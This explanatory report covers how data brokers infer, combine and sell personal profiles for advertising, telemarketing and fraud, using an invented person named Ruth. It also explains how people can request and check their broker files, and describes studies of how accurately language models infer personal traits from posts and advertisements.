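# How personal data inferred by AI is sold and used for advertising, telemarketing and scams

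## How a personal profile is built, sold and used

A personal profile is a set of records about one person that a company uses to decide whether to contact that person, what to offer them, and on what terms. *Explaining data broker* (Rijo, 2026) traces the trade in profiles to 1969, when Charles Ward founded a company in Conway, Arkansas, to build political mailing lists for the Democratic Party. That company became Acxiom, now one of the largest in the business.

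A modern personal profile contains the name and address found on a mailing list, plus many guesses about the person. According to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026), the files that volunteers requested from the largest brokers typically contained more than a thousand predictions about each person's traits and habits, including religion, body mass index and likely next car. Software had inferred most of these from other information.

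### Declared, observed and inferred data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sorts personal data by how a company obtained it. The consultation draft of its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) distinguishes three kinds: "provided" data (called declared data here), which a person actively hands over; observed data, which comes from the use of a service or device; and inferred data, which a company creates from the other two.

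Ruth, an invented example, is a 61-year-old American who lives with her father. When she joined her pharmacy's loyalty scheme, she entered her date of birth, which is declared data. The pharmacy's tills record that she buys glucose test strips every month, which is observed data. A broker's software then scores her as likely to have diabetes. That score is inferred data, and it is wrong because the strips are for her father.

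Every input in Ruth's case was accurate. The error was in what was inferred about her from her purchases, so checking the purchase records would not reveal it. A correct inference raises a different problem, because it circulates information the person may have chosen to keep private.

The same fact can also be declared to one party and inferred by another. Ruth's father told his doctor that he has diabetes, while an advertising company that guesses it from his web searches holds an inference. California law covers both. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, the state's attorney general and a deputy (Bonta and Lee, 2022) concluded that a consumer's right to know what a business has collected extends to inferences the business generated internally.

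### How identifiers join scattered records

An identifier is a value, such as an email address, a phone number or an advertising ID, that links records about one person. (An advertising ID is a code that a phone makes available to apps so that advertisers can recognise the device.) Ruth's records start out with separate companies, and each company has its own way of telling her apart from other people:

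| Record | Who holds it | Identifiers attached |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly purchases of test strips | Pharmacy chain | Email address, postal address |
| Repeated stops at a diabetes clinic | Maker of a weather app | Advertising ID |
| Chatbot conversation about breakfasts for diabetics | Tracking company | Hashed email address |
| Account in a coupon app | Maker of the coupon app | Email address, advertising ID |

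The pharmacy's record and the weather app's record share no identifier, so a broker can't join them directly. It needs the coupon app's record to link them, even though that record reveals nothing about Ruth's health. Ruth signed in to the coupon app with her email address, on the phone whose advertising ID the weather app also reads. A broker that obtains all these files can match the email address in the pharmacy's record to the coupon account, get the advertising ID from that account, and use it to find the clinic in the weather app's record.

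Companies link the chatbot record to other records through its hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the email address. Anyone who runs the same formula on the same address gets the same string, so two companies can match their records without showing each other the address. The hash hides the address from a casual reader, but it works just as well as an identifier.

Besides hashed emails and phone IDs, Rijo lists identifiers for internet-connected televisions and for households that companies derive from an internet address. These match people less precisely. Two people who share a router can look like one household, so a search that Ruth's father makes on his tablet may count towards her score.

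Chatbot conversations are the newest source of data for personal profiles. Many chatbot sites carry tracking pixels, which are pieces of code that report a visitor's actions to an advertising company, or similar scripts for analytics. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited the web interfaces of 42 AI chat platforms and found that 21 passed conversation titles to outside trackers and nine passed on users' prompts word for word. A substantial number also sent trackers the user's email address, which ties a chat to a person. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a smaller audit of nine services on web and mobile, found that several providers disclosed titles, prompts or screenshots, often along with a persistent user identifier.

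Measurements like these detect data leaving the browser or phone. They don't cover what a tracking company then does with the data on its own servers, so the two audits show that Ruth's chat could reach a profile, but not how often chats do.

### From a profile to a segment or a lead

Attribute inference means predicting a fact about someone from data that does not state it. Commonly, a company starts with people about whom it already knows the fact, perhaps from a survey. Its software looks for patterns in their purchases, movements and addresses, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble that group. Brokers usually cannot see people's bank accounts, and The Markup describes them modelling income and wealth from where people live, what they have bought and what similar consumers are worth. Many results are likelihoods, such as the scores from zero to 100 in the Acxiom files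 used for The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026).

A company can also use a simple rule to infer personal traits. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2025), alleged that the location-data company Gravy Analytics drew virtual boundaries around healthcare facilities and places of worship and sold lists of the people whose phones had been inside. According to the law firm Hunton, the complaint also alleged that the company made and sold inferences about medical conditions, political activities and religious beliefs. The news site CyberInsider reports that the groups on offer included "New Parents/Expecting" and "Likely Republican Voter".

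A segment is a group of people sold or targeted together because they share a recorded or predicted trait. The Markup (2023) found about 650,000 segments in a database on the website of one advertising platform, Xandr. To make a segment from people's scores for a trait, a broker picks a cut-off and includes everyone above it. A lower cut-off gives the broker a larger segment to sell, but usually a less accurate one.

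Three measures describe how good a segment is. The base rate is the share of a whole population that has a given trait. Precision is the share of people flagged as having the trait who really have it. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, or how much better the list is than a random one. Suppose that 10 per cent of the adults in Ruth's state have diabetes, and that a broker flags 1,000 adults of whom 300 have it:

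precision = 300 / 1,000 = 30 per cent

lift = 30 per cent / 10 per cent = 3

A company selling glucose monitors may be satisfied with the list, since its advertising money now reaches three times as many likely customers. Yet 700 of the 1,000 people on the list, including Ruth, are falsely labeled. The share of false labels can be even higher for rarer traits. If one person in a hundred has a condition, a list with a lift of 10 is still wrong about nine people in ten. Lift alone therefore gives a buyer little information about whether a particular person on the list has the trait.

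A lead is a record of a person said to be interested in a product, sold to those who want to contact them. Unlike a segment, which an advertiser can use without learning anyone's name, a lead is useful only if it includes contact details. Ruth becomes a lead when she enters her phone number in a web form for a free diabetic cookbook. The buyer relies on the seller's claim that she is interested, and perhaps that she agreed to be called.

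### Who takes part, and what each of them sells

Shops, apps and websites collect raw records from the people who use them, and data brokers combine those records. A data broker is a company that collects and sells data about people with whom it usually has no direct relationship. By Rijo's account, this definition excludes a retailer that profiles its own shoppers but includes a firm that buys those profiles, combines them with other data and resells the result. Few firms call themselves data brokers. They prefer "audience data provider" or "identity resolution vendor", so searching contracts and privacy policies for "data broker" can miss them. More than 575 companies had registered as data brokers in California by February 2026.

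Brokers also buy data from one another. The FTC (2014) studied nine brokers and found that they typically work without consumers' knowledge. Rijo notes that seven of the nine supplied data to others in the group. A trait may therefore have passed through several companies before one used it.

Advertising platforms make money by using personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, rather than by selling the data itself. The European guidelines give the example of a shoe company that wants a social network to advertise its winter sale to single men aged 30 to 45, between five and eight in the evening. The network uses its own data to find these men, shows them the advertisement and gives the company statistics on who responded.

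In customer-list targeting, the advertiser uploads the email addresses or phone numbers it already has, and the platform looks for matching accounts. Cox (2026) placed advertisements in ChatGPT and found that advertisers can do this there (*How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*). The advertiser cannot see which individuals matched, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*.

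A company can sell personal data itself, or it can sell advertisers access to the people the data describes. A buyer of data gets a copy, which it can resell or lose to a thief, and the seller has no practical way to get it back. An advertiser that buys access has to return to the platform for every campaign. A company can truthfully say that it does not sell personal data while earning most of its revenue from selling access.

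Selling advertisers access to an audience can also disclose data about the people in it. Many websites sell their advertising space in automated auctions that run while the page loads. The exchange sends bidders a message about the page and the visitor. Under OpenRTB, the technical standard for these messages, it can include the segments to which a data provider has assigned the visitor, so a bidder can learn them without buying the space. Clicks can also disclose this information. If an advertisement is shown only to a diabetes segment, everyone who clicks through belongs to that segment, and if a visitor then leaves a phone number, the advertiser can link it to the diabetes label.

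Lead sellers deal in that combination. Some run the web forms and others buy leads and resell them, so filling in one form can lead to calls from several companies.

Thieves copy data that others hold and add nothing to the profile. Here, a leak means any release of personal data to someone not meant to have it, including theft, accidental exposure and covert collection. A single company can be involved in both ordinary business and a leak. The security firm Koi found that browser extensions with more than eight million users captured whole chatbot conversations. Their publisher offered them as privacy and security tools, though its privacy policy did mention the collection. The publisher is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker.

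### Three places Ruth's record can end up

A maker of glucose monitors pays to reach a segment of people likely to have diabetes, and its advertisement appears beside a news story that Ruth is reading. The company does not know her name. It pays for the data as well as the advertising space. Buyers of outside data on The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform, used to spend close to 20 per cent of their media cost on that data, according to the platform's own figures, reported by Rijo.

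A call centre buys the cookbook lead, which contains Ruth's name, her phone number and the words "interested in diabetes supplies". An agent then calls to sell her an insurance plan.

A fraudster can get the same lead from a leaked database or by posing as a business, though the disguise is sometimes unnecessary. In 2021, US prosecutors charged the broker Epsilon over sales of consumer data to fraud schemes. The fraudster calls Ruth, offers her a free monitor and asks for her insurance number. Brokers' files can also help fraudsters choose their targets. The Markup reports that brokers predict whether someone has ever been a victim of fraud. A bank could use that prediction to protect a customer, but a criminal could also use it to find a target.

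### Four questions to ask of any case

To Ruth, all three contacts look alike: a stranger seems to know about diabetes in her house. Telling them apart takes four questions.

Ruth's mistaken label suggests that the trait was inferred rather than disclosed, but she might have ticked "diabetic" on the cookbook form with her father in mind. The wording of the original form or record would show which happened.

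An account of how the data moved should list each transfer, whether it was a sale, a grant of access or a leak, and the email address or other identifier attached to the record. Finding one company that held the trait is not enough, because the pharmacy, the weather app and the chatbot could each have supplied a clue to Ruth's supposed diabetes. Even proof that one of them shared data does not show that the caller used its copy.

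More than one company may have used Ruth's profile to reach her. A telemarketer may be a contractor working from a lead that one company bought for another. An advertisement involves at least an advertiser and a platform, and each made some of the choices that led to Ruth seeing it.

A call can fit its target by chance. If a fraudster with no data rings 10,000 adults in Ruth's state and offers each a free glucose monitor, about 1,000 of them will have diabetes, and many of those will be sure that somebody sold their medical records. Even when the caller did have a profile, the same script might have worked as well without it. To find out whether the profile made a difference, an investigator has to compare what happened to people on the list with what happened to similar people whom the same caller rang at random.

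## Getting a data broker's file and checking it for errors

An access request is a person's legal demand to see the data a company holds about them. It is Ruth's most direct way to find out whether a broker has scored her as diabetic, and in some states she will also learn which companies received her data. Checking the file for errors is harder than getting it, because many of its entries are predictions, and one person's file is not enough to work out how often a broker's predictions are right.

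### Finding the broker

Ruth may not know the name of the company that scored her, but she can start with a state registry. California, Vermont, Texas and Oregon keep lists of registered brokers, and a San Diego consumer group has combined them in a searchable database with contact details for privacy requests. In April 2025 the lists held 750 separate groups of brokers, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*

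A data broker may be missing from any one state's registry. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025) identified 475 brokers that had apparently not registered in Oregon. States define "data broker" differently, so some of those companies may not have been required to register there. Searching all the registries is worthwhile, wherever the person lives. The registries also lag behind current activity. The list that California released in March 2026 covers companies that operated as brokers in 2025.

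No registry shows which brokers hold a file on Ruth. The largest almost certainly do, since Acxiom says it has profiles of roughly 95 per cent of US adults. She could ask those first, then brokers that deal in health or location data, then any company named in the answers she receives. *Findings from helping 104 consumers access their own data from companies*, by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, estimated that a person would need about 30 hours to manage their data with every company that holds it. California lets people use an authorised agent to do this for them, and Consumer Reports acted as the agent for its 104 volunteers.

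### Making the request

The registry and the broker's privacy policy are better places to find the request form than a search engine, because some brokers have added "no index" code to their privacy pages. This code instructs search engines to leave a page out of their results, as the Joint Economic Committee Minority (2026) explains in a report to the US Congress. Journalists found it on pages where Californians ask for deletion. More brokers have since changed their practices, according to The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026).

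Ruth should ask the broker for the actual entries in her file, including inferences and scores, the source of each entry, and the names of the companies that received it. If she asks only what kinds of data the broker collects, she may get a general description that would apply to anyone.

She also has to give the broker an identifier it can search by. A company that files its records under advertising IDs may find nothing under "Ruth" and truthfully reply that it has no data. To get the weather app's record of her clinic visits, she would have to supply her phone's advertising ID, which would let the broker link that ID to her name, if it couldn't already.

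Identity checks create the same difficulty. Brokers have good reason to check who is asking, since stalkers and thieves could otherwise obtain other people's files. But people often have to supply more personal information to pass, and CyberScoop, a security news site, quotes researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that using one's privacy rights this way "introduces new privacy risks". At Acxiom, an employee calls anyone who makes the request by telephone and gives them an identity test. Anyone who fails receives no file and is only referred to the company's general privacy notice. Acxiom allows two reports in twelve months, so a badly worded request uses up one of the two. At LexisNexis Risk Solutions, according to its *OR DPA Summary of Consumer Rights*, the applicant fills in an online form and the company then sends a letter by post explaining how to open the report.

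An investigator should keep a dated copy of the request and of every reply. The legal deadline for a reply is counted from the request date, and the exact wording shows whether the broker answered the question.

### What the law makes a broker disclose

Ruth's rights depend on where she lives. The largest differences concern the companies that received her data:

| Where the person lives | What the company must disclose about recipients | Time to answer |
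|---|---|---|
| California | The categories of companies that received the data | 45 days, and in some cases 45 more |
| Oregon | A list of specific third parties | 45 days, and in some cases 45 more |
| Minnesota | A list of specific third parties | 45 days, and in some cases 45 more |
| European Union | The recipients' identities, unless the company cannot identify them | One month, and in some cases two more |

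Oregon's law was the first comprehensive state privacy law to give people a right to the names of the third parties that received personal data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *OCPA One Year Enforcement Report 2025* (2025). A company that needs an extra 45 days to answer a request must tell the person and explain why, according to the department's *Privacy Law FAQs for Consumers*. The law now also covers data that a car generates and bans the sale of precise location data, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Oregon Consumer Privacy Act* (2026). Minnesota residents can appeal a refusal. They can also question the result of an automated profiling decision, a right that no other state offers, according to Recording Law's *Minnesota MCDPA Consumer Rights*.

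Even a list of named companies may not show who received a particular person's data. Oregon lets a company choose whether to name the recipients of that person's data or the recipients of anyone's data. Minnesota allows the general list if the company does not keep a record of recipients for each person. Experian, a credit bureau that also sells marketing data, publishes a single list for residents of six states that includes Acxiom, Amazon and Disney. If Ruth found an insurer on such a list, she would know that it was a customer, but not whether it had bought her record, let alone the diabetes score.

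### Refusals, summaries and missing scores

Many requests produce nothing. Computer scientists at UC Irvine (2025) tested all 543 brokers then registered in California, and 43 per cent never responded to a request for access, as EFF reports. Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data*, based on a 2026 exercise across several states, found that a third of data brokers, and a quarter of companies overall, did not fulfil requests. The UC Irvine figure counts brokers that never responded, while Consumer Reports counted requests that went unfulfilled for any reason, so the lower rate in 2026 does not show improvement.

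A broker's failure to reply may be evidence that it broke the law, but it doesn't show whether the broker holds a file. California requires brokers to publish how many requests of each type they received, how many they granted or denied, and the mean and median number of days they took to respond (Stanford University, 2026). An investigator can compare these figures with a broker's failure to reply. Many brokers reported receiving no requests. If Ruth can prove that she sent a request to one of these brokers in the period covered, its published figure is wrong. Stanford University (2026) found that only 9 per cent of 522 registered brokers complied fully with the state's transparency rules.

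A broker's reply can also omit its marketing profile of a person, making it look as though the broker holds less data than it does. In 2012 the reporter Natasha Singer sent Acxiom a form and a five-dollar cheque and got back a list of her old addresses. According to Singer, in a passage reproduced on the blog PogoWasRight, Acxiom gave consumers only the data it used for risk management, such as bankruptcies and tax liens, and withheld their marketing profiles.

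The same mistake is possible today. If Ruth's file has no diabetes score, the broker may never have scored her, or it may calculate such scores only when a client orders them, or keep them under an identifier that she did not supply. Ruth can narrow this down by comparing the file with what the broker advertises. If its catalogue offers a segment of likely diabetics but her file contains no health predictions, she has grounds for a second request that names the segment.

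### What the Acxiom files contained

Acxiom now discloses far more than it sent Singer. In September 2026 The Markup, its parent newsroom CalMatters and Consumer Reports published an investigation based on files that volunteers had requested under the new state laws. By then, several brokers had sent back more than 100 files in total. The reporters focused on Acxiom because it is large and its answers were detailed.

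The reviewed Acxiom reports contained more than 3,000 categories of prediction. Many would interest an ordinary retailer, such as scores from zero to 100 for how likely people were to spend money at Nike or Buffalo Wild Wings, or to own any of dozens of car models. Acxiom also estimated people's alcohol use, the chance that they were short of food, whether they would get a mammogram and whether they could pay their medical bills.

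An accompanying explainer by The Markup and Consumer Reports says that large brokers' files included when a person last logged in to a computer, how much they had spent on furniture or dining out over several years, and guesses about how well they slept. Brokers made their health inferences without access to medical records, and the explainer reports that they sell such inferences to insurers and drug companies. Some profiles include a "lifetime value score", which rates how much a person is worth to a business as a customer.

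Tracey Reed, who works for a nonprofit in Oregon, received 58 pages from Acxiom. They listed her supposed income, education and employment over time, her online shopping, her gifts to charity, and the latitude and longitude of her home. Reed said much of the information was incorrect, but this is one person's judgement of one file, with no count of right and wrong entries. People who volunteer for such a project may also differ from everyone else. The investigation is much stronger evidence of what Acxiom predicts than of how often it is right.

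The privacy experts the reporters interviewed thought the buyers were the most revealing part of the files. The files named more than 100 companies, including the insurers GEICO and State Farm, the banks Citi and JPMorgan Chase, and Janssen Pharmaceuticals. Reed's file listed dozens that had bought data or inferences about her. Consumer Reports disclosed that it also uses broker data, including Acxiom's, to help estimate who might become a member, but said it does not use the data to set prices.

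Acxiom says publicly that it takes "a proactive approach in protecting consumer privacy". In a notice on its website, it adds that it promotes appropriate use of personal information within its industry and that "qualified companies" use its marketing data. In a separate notice, Acxiom says that people's information may help to train and calibrate its AI models, and that it passes on identifiable purchases by category, such as "health & beauty products". A buyer could therefore learn that Ruth shops for health products without seeing the test strips, and then draw its own wrong conclusion.

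### What data costs, and who can buy it

An access request shows the data trade from the perspective of the person described. Researchers have also studied it from the buyer's side, by posing as customers or actually buying data. Sherman (2021), in *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on US Individuals*, found that brokers typically sell or license ready-made databases, and that outsiders knew little about the transactions beyond what journalists had reported.

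For the 2023 Duke University study *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, Joanne Kim contacted 37 brokers about buying data on conditions such as depression and anxiety. Eleven were willing and able to sell it. One asked $275 for 5,000 aggregated counts of mental health records, while others wanted $75,000 or $100,000 a year for a licence. These prices are hard to compare because a count describes a group, while a licence may cover millions of named people. In another Duke study that year, Justin Sherman and colleagues bought data on US military personnel, some of it with names and contact details, for as little as 12 cents a record. Brokers' checks on the buyer varied widely in both studies.

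Both tested what a researcher with a modest budget could get at the time, and the law has changed since. A 2024 federal law bars data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to companies controlled by foreign adversaries such as China and Russia, but sales abroad have continued. *The 33 Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors*, by the Washington privacy research group EPIC, takes its count from California's 2026 registry. Brokers fill in the registry themselves, and EPIC warns that some may have wrongly reported no such sales.

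### Checking one person's file

Ruth's next job is to work through her file and mark each entry as right, wrong or impossible to check. It helps to write down the true answers first, because a plausible guess about one's own spending is easy to accept after seeing it in print. Different entries need different evidence:

| Entry in the file | What to check it against | A common reason for an error |
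|---|---|---|
| Past address | Leases, bills | The broker merged two people's records |
| Purchase category | Receipts, loyalty account | She bought the item for someone else |
| Household income | Tax return | A model relied on what her neighbours earn |
| Score of 80 for diabetes | Nothing in her own records is enough | One person cannot show whether a likelihood was right |

People need to know what a score means before they can call it wrong. If 80 means an 80 per cent chance of having diabetes, then about 80 of every 100 people with that score should have it, and Ruth may be one of the other 20. The number might instead be a rank, meaning that she resembles known diabetics more than 80 per cent of people do, which is a much weaker claim, especially for a rare condition. Suppose that 2 per cent of adults have some illness. A fifth of adults rank at 80 or above, so even if the model put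 every sick person in that top fifth, only one in ten people in it would be ill.

Conflicting entries are easier to judge because the person they describe can tell without outside evidence that at least one is wrong. One file in The Markup's explainer contained six different guesses at the same person's age, so at least five were wrong. The file doesn't show which age a buyer would have received.

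A label that appears in several brokers' files is not much more likely to be correct if the brokers got it from the same source. For example, if three files list Ruth as diabetic, two of the brokers may have bought the label from the third. If the brokers disclose where they got it, Ruth can tell whether the three entries are independent.

Many published error rates measure the share of people who found an error in their file, not the share of entries that were wrong. In *Data Aggregators* (Pierce and Ackerman, 2005), 67 per cent of participants found at least one significant error in their basic biographical data from Acxiom, and 73 per cent did in data from ChoicePoint, another large broker. This share rises with the length of the file. If every entry has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the rest, a file with 100 entries has a 63 per cent chance of containing a mistake,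 and a file with 3,000 entries is practically certain to contain one.

A brief file can look accurate for the same reason. For a 2014 report, the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, had volunteers request their files from four brokers. American Banker's *Data Sold to Lenders Is Full of Errors* says that 12 of 15 files from ID Analytics were correct but contained only bare-bones information. Another broker, eBureau, also estimated people's incomes, and got them wrong in seven of its 15 files. To compare brokers fairly, an investigator should count the errors in the same few traits in every file.

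### Checking a whole segment

A regulator can test how well a broker predicts diabetes by drawing a large random sample from the broker's diabetes segment and establishing, with the people's consent, how many of them have the condition. The share who have it is the segment's precision. The base rate is the share who have diabetes in the population from which the broker drew the segment. Dividing the precision by the base rate gives the lift.

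The following example starts with a trait that 2 per cent of adults have. A broker's model catches 80 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 adults, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Do not have it | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

precision = 1,600 / 6,500 = 24.6 per cent

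lift = 24.6 per cent / 2 per cent = 12.3

A buyer of 10,000 flagged names therefore gets about 2,460 people with the trait and 7,540 without it. A random list of the same length would include about 200 people with the trait. The model wrongly flags only a small share of the people without the trait, but they outnumber those with it by 49 to one, so these errors still make up most of the list.

The broker could truthfully advertise this model as 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 94,700 of the 100,000 adults correctly. But a model that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless for a rare trait, and an investigator who sees such a figure in a sales brochure should ask for the precision.

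If the model found all 2,000 true cases, precision would rise only to 29 per cent. Cutting the false flags from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 62 per cent, even if the model still caught only 80 per cent of true cases.

Sample size also matters. If the regulator checks 400 people from the segment and finds that 25 per cent have the trait, the margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points. A sample of 400 from the general population is much less useful, because only about eight people in it will have the trait, and chance could move the estimated lift from 12 to anywhere between 7 and 40. For rare traits, a large official survey is a safer source for the base rate.

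A high lift may also come from something as simple as age. Diabetes is more common among older people, so a broker that flagged every adult over 60, using no other information, would have a higher share of people with diabetes on its list than a random list would. Comparing the segment's diabetes rate with the rate among people of the same age shows how much the broker's other data added.

Commercial segments have done much worse than this example when researchers tested them. In *Frontiers: How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019), Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield examined more than 90 audiences from 19 data brokers in three field tests. Quality varied greatly. On average, using the brokers' profiles raised the chance of reaching someone with a given trait by 0 to 77 per cent, depending on the test, which is a lift of 1 to 1.77. Many of the traits were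 common ones, such as sex and age group, which limits how high lift can go. If half the population is male, a perfect list of men has a lift of only 2. The low figures therefore do not rule out a high lift for a rare illness, but they do show that people in a segment may not have the trait it is named for.

Accuracy can also differ between groups of people. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, found that both Experian's coverage and the accuracy of its data differed by race, even after they controlled for age, gender and poverty. A single precision figure for a whole segment would hide such differences, so a test should report precision for each group separately.

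Models have changed a good deal since 2019, but the Acxiom files from 2026 cannot show whether segments have improved as the models changed. Testing that would require comparing many people's scores with the facts about each person.

### Why a mostly wrong list can still pay

A buyer cares about the cost of reaching a customer. Suppose a company sells a product for people with the trait in the example. Each letter costs $1 to send, one in 20 recipients with the trait buys the product, and each sale brings in $100 before postage. Nobody without the trait buys it.

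Each correct name is then worth $5 on average, so the mailing covers its postage when one name in five is correct. A random list of 10,000 contains 200 correct names, which bring in $1,000 against $10,000 in postage. The flagged list contains 2,460 and brings in $12,300, which leaves $2,300 after postage, or 23 cents a name, to pay for the data. At 12 cents a name, which the Duke researchers paid for their cheapest military records, the company would make $1,100 even though three in four names on the list are wrong.

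The sum comes out differently for online advertisements, which cost far less to show than a letter does to post. A data fee can then be a large part of the bill. If the advertiser values only the people who have the trait, the data pays for itself when

lift > 1 + (data fee / cost of the advertising space)

An advertiser whose data fee is 20 per cent of its media cost needs a lift above 1.2 for the data to be worth buying. If the fee equals the media cost, the advertiser needs a lift above 2, which is more than the brokers' profiles achieved on average in any of the 2019 tests. Neumann and colleagues also concluded from their own cost figures that bought audiences were often uneconomic except where the advertising space was expensive.

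### What a false label costs the person described

The company in the example loses a dollar on each wrong name, but the harm to the person depends on what the buyer does with the label. A mistaken letter about glucose monitors may only annoy Ruth, though it could also suggest to a housemate or a visitor that she is ill. A lender that relies on a wrong income estimate could deny someone an offer of credit, and that person would be unlikely to learn why. People can also miss out on a good offer when the label isn't applied to them. In the example, 400 people with the trait never get the letter.

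The buyer has little reason to look for these errors. If Ruth throws the letter away, the company's records will look the same as if she had diabetes and already owned a monitor. Her failure to reply doesn't correct the score, so the broker can go on selling it.

Ruth can correct her record herself in states that give her the right, including California, Oregon and Minnesota. But the companies that bought the record still have their copies, so she also has to write to each of them, and she needs their names to do that. Residents of Oregon and Minnesota can demand the names, but if the broker gives her only a general list of its buyers, some of the companies on it will never have held her record.

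## Testing what an AI system can work out about a person

A company that wants to know whether Ruth is likely to have diabetes can buy a score from a data broker. It can also collect her posts on a public forum and ask a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to guess. Researchers have tested how accurate these guesses are, and their results can help an investigator judge whether a stranger could have inferred a fact about Ruth without anyone disclosing it.

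### How an inference test works

To test attribute inference, researchers give a model material about people whose traits they know. The material does not state those traits. The model guesses each trait, and the researchers count how often it is right.

The best way to get the correct answers for a test is usually to ask the people themselves, for example with a questionnaire. Some researchers instead read the material and infer its author's traits. Their test then measures how often the model agrees with them, and it leaves out every trait they could not infer.

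A score means little without something to compare it with. If 80 of the 100 people in a test are retired, someone who says "retired" every time will be right about 80 of them without reading anything. Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a good score:

| Compare the model's score with | What a better score rules out |
|---|---|
| Answers picked at random | Blind luck |
| The commonest answer in national statistics | General knowledge of the country's population |
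| The commonest answer among the people tested | A lopsided group in which one answer is usually right |
| Human guessers with the same material | Clues so plain that any reader would have spotted them |
| The same model with only the person's name | Memory of the person, or a guess based on the name |

### From Facebook Likes to Reddit comments

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) predicted people's traits from the pages they had liked on Facebook. The software reduced the Likes to a smaller set of patterns, then used standard regression to predict each trait. It correctly told gay men from straight men in 88 per cent of cases, and Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent.

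Those percentages come from comparing people in pairs. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88 per cent of the time. A list of all the men it flags as gay could be much less accurate, for the same reason that a broker's list of people with a rare illness could be.

Other traits were harder to predict. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports correlations of only 0.29 to 0.43 between predictions and personality test scores. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of at most 0.43 between Americans' incomes and predictions from their Likes and status updates. Those predictions therefore explained less than a fifth of the variation in income.

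All these predictions required software trained on a large set of people whose traits were known. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could infer traits without such a set. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including location, age and income. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. The best result was 85 per cent correct with one guess and 95 per cent with three, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers.

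The authors labelled the users' traits themselves, using search engines for the hardest cases. The 85 per cent figure is therefore a rate of agreement with careful human readers on traits those readers could detect. The comments also came from 381 forums chosen because people were likely to reveal personal details there, so a typical Reddit user may be harder to profile.

Since then, researchers have compared models' guesses with people's own answers, tested models on material the person did not write, and let models search the web.

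### Guessing traits from advertisements

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could profile people using only the advertisements they saw. People have little control over these advertisements, although they can decide what to post. The data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded the advertisements in their Facebook feeds between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire about themselves. After filtering, the dataset contained about 435,000 ad impressions (single showings of an advertisement) from 891 people.

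Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each advertisement in words, including its brand and product. It then read the descriptions from one session, a run of 3 to 50 advertisements with no gap longer than about six and a half minutes. It guessed the viewer's gender, age, income, education, employment and preferred political party, and summarised its reasons. Finally, it read all of a person's summaries and guessed again.

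Gemini's guesses from a single session were weak. It was right about gender 59 per cent of the time, political party 35 per cent and income bracket 10 per cent. Shuffling the advertisements within a session made almost no difference, so the model was relying on what was advertised, not the order.

Combining all of a person's sessions gave better results. In this table, the figures for the commonest answer among the volunteers follow from their questionnaires:

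| Trait | Possible answers | Commonest answer nationally | Commonest answer among the volunteers | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 36% | 64% | 75% |
| Age bracket | 7 | 21% | 21% | 41% |
| Employment | 3 | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Education | 3 | 22% | 42% | 45% |
| Party | 5 | 3% | 37% | 40% |
| Income bracket | 12 | 9% | 16% | 9% |

Chen and colleagues compared the model's answers with guesses based on national statistics, mostly from the census, which makes the model look better than it was. Slightly more than half of Australians are female, so the census-based guess was "female" for everyone, although nearly two thirds of the volunteers were men. The guess for party preference, based on national figures, was the Liberal–National Coalition, which only 28 of the 891 volunteers preferred. Answering "Labor" every time would have been correct for 37 per cent of the volunteers,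 almost as many as the model got right.

The model did well on gender and age, with age guesses less than one bracket off on average. It did poorly on income, choosing the right bracket no more often than the census-based guess did. Its average error on income was 2.7 brackets, compared with 3.1 for the census-based guess, so the advertisements contained only a little information about people's incomes.

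For education, employment and political party, Gemini was only three to five percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer among the volunteers. However, it correctly identified some people in the less common groups, whom that method would always miss. The advertisements therefore contained some information about these traits, but not enough to infer them reliably for any one person.

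Six human raters also guessed the traits of the viewers in 100 sessions. They averaged 74 per cent on gender, about level with the best models, GPT-5 at 76 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75. On education, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51 per cent and the humans 34. On political party, the humans averaged 25 per cent and the models scored between 25 and 32, so all of them did worse than they would have by guessing "Labor" every time. The comparison is imperfect, because the humans looked at the advertisements' images while the models read written descriptions of them. With only 100 sessions, a difference of a few points could be chance.

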